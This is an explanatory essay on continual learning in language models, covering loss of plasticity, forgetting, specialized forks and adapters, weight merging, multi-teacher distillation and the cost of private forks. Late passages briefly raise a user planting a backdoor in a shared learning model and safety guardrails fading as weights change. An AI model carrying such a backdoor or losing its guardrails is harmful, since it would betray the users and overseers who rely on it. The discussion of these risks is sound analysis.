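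*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the most recent formal version of the hypothesis, makes a broader claim. It treats the agent as a small part of the world the agent is trying to predict, like a pattern of cells inside Conway's Game of Life, so the world is always bigger than the agent, however large the agent is. The paper shows that in this setting any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

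This result depends on the agent's assigned goal, which is to keep behaving in ways that would be hard to predict without further learning but become predictable with it. An agent that stops learning does badly at that. A payroll department has a different goal, and a model that already handles its work well might have little need to keep changing.

If the big world hypothesis is right about workplaces, a model should specialize, and becoming good at its local work would make its abilities uneven. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, that different models are converging on a shared representation of reality. A model that got close enough to such a representation might need to learn little in any particular office. Both hypotheses may be partly true, since a model with general knowledge of accounting would still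 have to learn which of a company's forms are out of date.

### Networks that stop learning

Even a model that forgets nothing may gradually lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The tasks did not get harder on average. On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs.

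In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of picture, adding five at a time. It kept training on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its units had become almost completely inactive.

A simulated ant learning to walk did even worse. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed on every attempt, even though the ground never changed.

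If language models behaved the same way, their strengths would depend on the order of their work, because they would improve more at tasks from the first few months than at later ones. Dohare and colleagues did not test this because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. A language model adapting to one office might also never face anything like 2,000 unrelated tasks.

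In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues found that discouraging large weights often helped networks keep learning, but their own method, continual backpropagation, worked best. It adds one step to ordinary training, resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random starting values so that the network has fresh units to learn with. They conclude that methods built for one-time learning don't work for continual learning, but that better ones "are not hard to find".

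Sutton is equally confident about forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have an interest in this being true, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. The main experiments from 2024 don't establish it, because they measured how well networks learned new things, and Dohare and colleagues explicitly treat forgetting as a different problem. Continual backpropagation resets little-used units, which could even harm an ability that a model rarely needs.

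Sutton's more recent design, *The Oak Architecture*, gives every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns. This could protect old abilities by slowing changes to the weights they depend on. But in the earlier two-weight example, a lower rate only delayed the damage, so the system would still need some reminder of the old task.

### Does learning cost more for a general model?

O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, think specialization is the solution to forgetting. They work at Baseten, which they say is building infrastructure to run thousands of specialized models, so the company would benefit if customers agreed.

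The central claim is that continual learning gets harder as a model becomes more general. Different parts of a network communicate through shared internal signals. If one part starts using a new signal for danger while another still responds only to the old one, the connection breaks. A model with broad knowledge has more of these connections to maintain whenever it learns, so it can change less freely than a model that handles only insurance claims. The argument extends to people, who avoid the problem by specializing. A surgeon, for example, doesn't also know tax law, fluid dynamics and Mandarin.

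O'Neill and Partridge also say that this burden grows faster than the number of things a model knows. This could happen if training in each area can disturb all the others. A model that keeps learning in ten areas would then have 90 possible disturbances, while one that keeps learning in 100 areas would have 9,900, which is 110 times as many for ten times the areas. But if most areas hardly overlap inside the network, most of those disturbances will be negligible.

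The essay contains no measurements of how the damage to existing skills grows, and the comparison with people is weak. The surgeon probably doesn't know Mandarin because she never had time to study it, not because learning it would have made her a worse surgeon. Her case shows that learning takes time, which is much less of a limit for a model that can run as thousands of copies.

Some evidence from other researchers also suggests this. In the Spanish experiment by Marek and colleagues, the model with little spare capacity could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. But that model had trained on more text, not necessarily on more subjects, so the experiment doesn't directly test generality.

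The appendix to the same Baseten essay describes contrary evidence from a study in which models learned seven tasks in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning they forgot a lot, but with reinforcement learning they kept almost all of their earlier performance, without replay. If changing the training method removes most of the forgetting, breadth can't be the main cause, at least over seven tasks.

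Generality may even help a model learn new things with less disruption to what it already knows. In the early experiments, networks absorbed new items less disruptively if they had first learned the structure of the subject. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, has been testing the related idea that if a language model can tell from its context which task it is doing, training may change the weights for that task more selectively. A broadly trained model should be better at recognizing the task than one that has seen only insurance claims.

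To test this directly, researchers could train models of the same size on the same amount of text, using few subjects for some models and many for others. They could then teach every model the same new job and measure how much each old ability declines on average. If O'Neill and Partridge are right, the models trained on more subjects should show a larger average decline. Until someone runs this test, their claim is plausible for small models with little spare capacity but unproven for large ones.

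Even a specialized model needs a good deal of general ability. An insurance model has to read doctors' letters, add up costs, follow instructions and write politely to people who have just lost a house. O'Neill and Partridge recognize part of this problem when they contrast a model that summarizes documents with one that acts as an employee, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. Narrowing what a model learns makes summarizing documents easier, but acting as an employee still requires broad ability.

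## Would copies of one model grow apart, and could their lessons be combined?

The case for specialized models depends on each one learning separately from its own customer. A developer could instead combine what is learned from all customers, or keep one shared model and add a small separate part for each customer. Users would find quite different strengths and weaknesses depending on the approach.

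### One shared model, forks or adapters

Cursor updates one shared model from everyone's use, so all its users get a model with the same strengths and weaknesses, and the developer has only one model to test. The model improves most at work that many customers have in common, while the habits of a single office have little effect on it. When customers' rules conflict, the model can follow each customer's rule only if something in the context shows whose document it is. For example, one firm may write the day before the month while another writes the month first.

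A developer could instead give each customer a fork, a copy whose weights change separately. A fork can learn the local rule without confusing other customers, and any damage affects only the customer using it. But the forks' strengths and weaknesses will diverge, and someone would have to test each one.

With adapters, all customers share one frozen model. Their profiles can still differ a good deal, but a customer can get the original profile back by removing the adapter. When the developer improves the shared model, each adapter may need testing or retraining because it learned to correct the old weights.

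Snowflake's *Cortex Training* already lets customers train openly available models on records of their own agents' work, either by changing all the weights, which creates a fork, or by training an adapter.

### Who could afford a fork?

In August 2026, Patel predicted in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI minds will become more diverse. He counts fewer than five prominent ones today, all similar because they trained on roughly the same data. Copies that learn from different experience could become very different from one another. The prediction follows if customers have their own forks of a model, but there may still be only a handful of minds if each developer pools what its copies learn into one shared model.

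Patel also expects forks to favour large organizations, because a set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once. He estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs to generate more than 2,400 sequences of text simultaneously to reach that efficiency. One person running a private fork, one sequence at a time, might use computing power at least 100 times less efficiently.

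The estimate comes from *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture that the head of the chip start-up MatX gave on Patel's podcast. To write the next token of every text in a batch, the chips load the model's weights from memory once, then do a separate set of multiplications for each text. With a small batch, they spend most of their time loading. The two times are equal when:

batch size = 300 × (total weights / weights used per token)

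The 300 is roughly how many multiplications a current chip can do in the time it takes to load one weight. The fraction matters because DeepSeek V3 uses only some of its weights for each token. Pope assumed it uses 32 of its 256 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, so the fraction is 256/32, or 8, and the batch is 300 × 8, or 2,400.

That is probably too low, because the formula uses weights, not experts. The same lecture gives about 37 billion weights in use out of 700 billion, a ratio of about 19, which raises the batch to about 5,700. Pope also left out the memory that each text's context takes up, and said that in practice engineers double or triple the result. All of this makes a private fork more expensive to run. However, a model that uses all its weights for every token would need a batch of about 300.

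The estimated penalty for a single user is more robust. With one text in progress, the chips need to load only the weights used for that text's next token, and loading them takes about 300 times as long as multiplying by them. Some models reduce this penalty by drafting several tokens ahead and checking them together. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports a speed-up of up to 2.6 times from this method. If a single user got the full benefit, the penalty would still be about 115 times.

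The number of employees an organization needs depends on how much its agents write. If each employee has one agent writing for a tenth of the day, it needs 24,000 employees to keep 2,400 texts in progress. If each keeps five agents writing all day, 480 employees are enough. A small firm could also save up work that isn't urgent and run it together overnight.

Patel also says his argument applies only if learning a company's work requires changing all the weights. With adapters, requests from many small customers can share a batch, since nearly all the weights they use are the same. Nobody has shown that an adapter can hold everything a model would learn in a year at work. If it can, a dentist's office would not need a fork, and large organizations would have much less of an economic advantage.

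### Is it efficient for unused abilities to fade?

In an October 2026 column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal welcomes specialization. He compares today's models to Swiss Army knives because developers, who can't know where a model will be used, give it more abilities than any one user will need. He thinks it would be far more efficient for a model that learns at work to start with basic abilities and excel only in its own field, while general abilities irrelevant to its role "fade away". In his example, a law firm's model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to an associate's draft, until it represents the combined judgement of the firm's best lawyers.

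One reasonable argument for this is that a law firm using a very large model pays, with every request, for a network also trained on chemistry and song lyrics. A small model that learned the law on the job would cost less to run and, if O'Neill and Partridge are right about the drawbacks of generality, would also be easier to update.

However, the saving comes from using a smaller network, not from forgetting. A model that has forgotten chemistry still has the same number of weights and does the same number of multiplications for each token. Forgetting frees useful capacity only if the network is nearly full and has more to learn.

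Training a model for a job may also erode abilities that the job needs, whereas the column assumes that the irrelevant ones will fade. Interference depends on which weights the tasks share, and a needed ability may share more weights with the new task than an irrelevant one. Doctors need arithmetic to calculate doses, but Qwen's school mathematics score collapsed after Abro and Tahir's unprotected medical training, perhaps partly because the format of its answers changed. The column also warns that a model may forget its safety guardrails as its weights change. A law firm's ordinary work rarely calls on those guardrails, so by the column's logic they would be among the first abilities to fade.

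It is also hard to predict what knowledge a job will never need. For example, the firm's next client may have a dispute about a chemical patent.

### Three uneven forks and one even team

Suppose a company has three kinds of work and a fork for each. Every fork has a z-score of 2 in its own job and 0, the human average, in the other two. The company could send every task to the right fork, or it could send some to the wrong one. In the last row of the table, half the tasks from job C go to the wrong fork.

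| | Job A | Job B | Job C | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Fork B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Fork C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Every task goes to the right fork | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Half of job C goes to the wrong fork | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.47 |

A group of copies can have even abilities as a whole even if each copy is uneven. Human workplaces are organized this way. A hospital can employ surgeons who are poor accountants because it also employs accountants. For someone who sends in a task and gets back a result, the evenness of the team matters more than that of any member.

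The last row shows one way this fails. The company needs a way to sort tasks by type, and if it sorts one type badly, the team's performance becomes uneven even though the forks haven't changed. An email about a late payment, for example, might belong to invoicing, legal or whoever looks after the client. A fork may not detect that it has been given the wrong task, just as the nutrition model failed to identify requests that had nothing to do with food.

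Tasks that need two skills at once are harder still. Suppose each fork gets its own part of a task right 90% of the time and a part from another field right 50% of the time. If errors are independent, a fork working alone completes 45% of tasks that need both skills. If the company can split the task so that each fork does its own part, the two forks complete 81%. Some tasks split easily, as in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, where one model estimated the carbohydrates in a meal and another wrote the reply in the right language. A contract whose price depends on a formula is harder to split, because changing a clause may change the formula, and changing the formula may require a new clause. Two human specialists would work through these changes together. Forks could also exchange drafts, but each would have to understand enough of the other's work to notice a problem with it.

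For such tasks it would be better to have one model that had learned everything the forks learned.

### Averaging the forks

Forks of one model have the same number of weights in the same places, so engineers can average them. If the original weights are θ₀ and the three forks have changed them by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, the average is:

θ = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃) / 3

Averaging the three forks divides every change by three, so the merged model keeps only a third of what each fork learned. If scores rose in proportion to the changes, and the changes did not interfere, the merged model in the example would score about 0.67 in all three jobs. A method called task arithmetic multiplies the sum of the changes by a number the engineers choose, instead of dividing it by three. With a multiplier of 1, the merged model would score 2 in every job under the same assumptions. Real changes do interfere, which limits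 how large the multiplier can be.

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) essentially ran the three-fork example. They used reinforcement learning to turn copies of a language model with 3 billion weights into three specialists, one each in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Sending every question to the right specialist raised the average score from 25.67 to 32.35. The researchers then tried to achieve the same improvement with a single model. The table shows the share of each specialist's gain that the single model recovered, calculated from the reported scores.

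| How they made one model | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 32% | 53% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 70% | 117% | 53% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three at once | 59% | 29% | 52% | 49% |
| Distillation, simplest version | 53% | 40% | 23% | 36% |
| Distillation, balanced version | 71% | 100% | 84% | 83% |

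Averaging recovered 33% overall, almost exactly the third expected from the simple argument, but the separate results vary enough that the close match is partly luck. Task arithmetic did far better and even outperformed the programming specialist at programming.

Other results are similarly mixed. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), merging models that handle more than text closed 67% of the gap between the original and its specialists. The paper also cites one study in which a plain average of text specialists closed less than half the gap, and another in which merging recovered most of the gains. Harmon and colleagues found that merging failed when training had moved the weights far apart, which might happen to forks that learn separately for years. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by training all their specialists from the same model in a single stage.

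### Distilling several specialists into one model

The other way to combine specialists is distillation. As in the self-distillation experiments, the student learns from its own attempts, but now it has several teachers, one for each subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) writes the quantity to minimize as:

L = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialistᵢ)

where wᵢ is the importance the developer gives to each specialist. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then distilled more than ten of them into one model. This replaced the stage in which its previous model had practised many subjects together by reinforcement learning. The company claims that it largely avoids the losses that often come with merging weights or mixing subjects.

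Using more specialists need not add much computation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made from twelve specialists that act as its teachers. Each question goes to exactly one of them, so their total work depends on the number of questions rather than on the number of teachers. DeepSeek keeps its teachers in central storage, loads each one when needed, and describes the possible number of teachers as effectively unlimited. In principle, a developer could therefore distill hundreds of customers' forks, if it could tell which fork was the best teacher for each question.

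Xiaomi compared its student with the best teacher available for each test. Where no specialist was better, the teacher was the student's own earlier version. These are 8 of its 12 results:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
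| Customer service with tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Hard chat requests (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 tests. Some of this may be due to the rewards for correct results that Xiaomi normally adds to the distillation. However, the student gained less than a third of the web-research specialist's advantage, and it became worse at creative writing. These results contradict the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field.

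The web-research specialist was the only one in the comparison trained by supervised fine-tuning, which may explain the poor result. Supervised fine-tuning tends to move a model further from its original behaviour than reinforcement learning does, so a student that learns from its own attempts may rarely try what such a teacher has learned to do. Xiaomi does not test this explanation.

Gao and colleagues found a more mundane reason for uneven results. In their simplest version of distillation, instruction following made up 20.3% of the questions but only 0.99% of the tokens that the student learned from, because those answers are short and mathematical reasoning is long. Training weighted subjects by their number of tokens, so instruction following had little influence on it. The balanced version gave more weight to short answers and to subjects where the student was still far behind its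 teacher. It also recalculated the student's probabilities before every step to keep them current. Together, these changes raised the recovered share of instruction following from 23% to 84%.

The same thing could happen with lessons from work. A copy that writes software all day produces far more text than one that answers customers in two sentences. If a developer distilled both into one model without correcting for length, that model would learn mostly from the copy that writes software.

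### Can the combined model use two skills together?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled pairs of skills into a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, using separate training questions for each skill. They then tested the model on tasks that need both skills, which are the tasks a team of specialists handles worst.

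| Skills learned separately | Test that needs both | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and using tools | Fixing bugs in real software | 6.63 | 8.05 |
| Programming and long documents | Questions about long programs | 44.00 | 44.00 |
| Mathematics and long documents | Calculations from long documents (DocMath) | 55.38 | 60.63 |
| Mathematics and long documents | Long arithmetic problems (GSM-Infinite) | 50.88 | 49.75 |

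The student improved at most of the separate skills, but that didn't reliably help it combine them. The clearest case is questions about long programs. The student got better at both programming and long documents, yet its score on these questions stayed at 44, while its two teachers scored 50 and 58. Learning both skills was still better than learning only one, since students that had learned just one scored 42 and 40.

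These teachers were stronger models rather than forks of the student, so we can't expect a small student to match them. Comparing the student with its own earlier score is fairer, but the result is still disappointing. Part of the solution may be to train on tasks that need both skills, which this experiment deliberately left out. An employer could collect such tasks, because they are common in real work.

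Combining specialists can also pass on their damage. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues made three specialists from the Qwen model itself, each trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and distilled them back into it in various combinations. The combined models did well on problems like the training problems, but on harder ones they scored an average of 11.2 points below the original. Models trained on the same mixtures of problems by reinforcement learning lost 15.7 points.

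The researchers reduced this kind of loss by using the original model as an extra teacher. A student taught by one mathematics specialist also practised programming questions with the original model as its teacher. Its score on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original's 65.8%, while its score on the specialist's own problems fell by only 0.18 points. AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so the improvement amounts to solving two more. Still, a developer that merges forks will always have the original model, and using it as an extra teacher requires few extra resources.

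None of these reports describes combining forks that learned from real customers. The specialists in them have clear subjects, and the developer knows which teacher to use for each question. Forks from two accounting firms would overlap almost completely and sometimes contradict each other. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that any such method needs a way to handle conflicts between its teachers. With customers' forks, the developer would also have to decide which lessons are safe to share. Patel asks how the developer could stop a user from planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw the user could later exploit, in a model that learns from everyone. The law firm in the *Mint* column would object for a different reason, because it would not want to give its best lawyers' judgement to competitors.

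### How much would another thousand copies teach?

Distillation would let a developer collect lessons from far more jobs than any person could do. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the idea of a "hive mind", in which specialized agents would do jobs and bring back what they learned for a central model to absorb in batches.

Patel expected diminishing returns from adding more agents. The first 1,000 agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the next 1,000 would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guessed that progress might follow a power law in the number of agents, with each further improvement taking many times more agents.

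Whether he is right depends on how rare the useful lessons are. If a situation comes up in a fraction *p* of jobs, the chance that at least one of *n* agents meets it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 agents each do one job, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them meets a situation that comes up in one job in a thousand. With 2,000 agents the chance is 86%, so the second thousand adds much less than the first. For a situation that comes up in one job in a million, the chance is only 0.1% with 1,000 agents and 63% with a million. A shared model would therefore learn to handle common situations faster than rare ones. But meeting a situation once may not be enough to learn it, because models need many more examples than people do.

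In December 2025, Patel argued that diminishing returns would keep any company from pulling far ahead. By August 2026, he expected the benefits of being ahead to accelerate, because the best model would attract the most work and learn the most from it. He also expected continual learning to make it harder for customers to switch suppliers, because changing models would be like firing an employee who had spent months learning how the organization works.

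These predictions concern different lessons, so they conflict less than they seem to. The millionth copy working as a consultant may add almost nothing to what a shared model has learned about consulting. But it may be the only copy that has learned how a particular client likes to work, and that knowledge is worth as much to the client however many other copies exist. A rival could catch up on the general lessons by deploying a few thousand agents of its own, but it could learn the lessons specific to that client only by working for them, unless the client had kept those lessons in notes that a new model could read.
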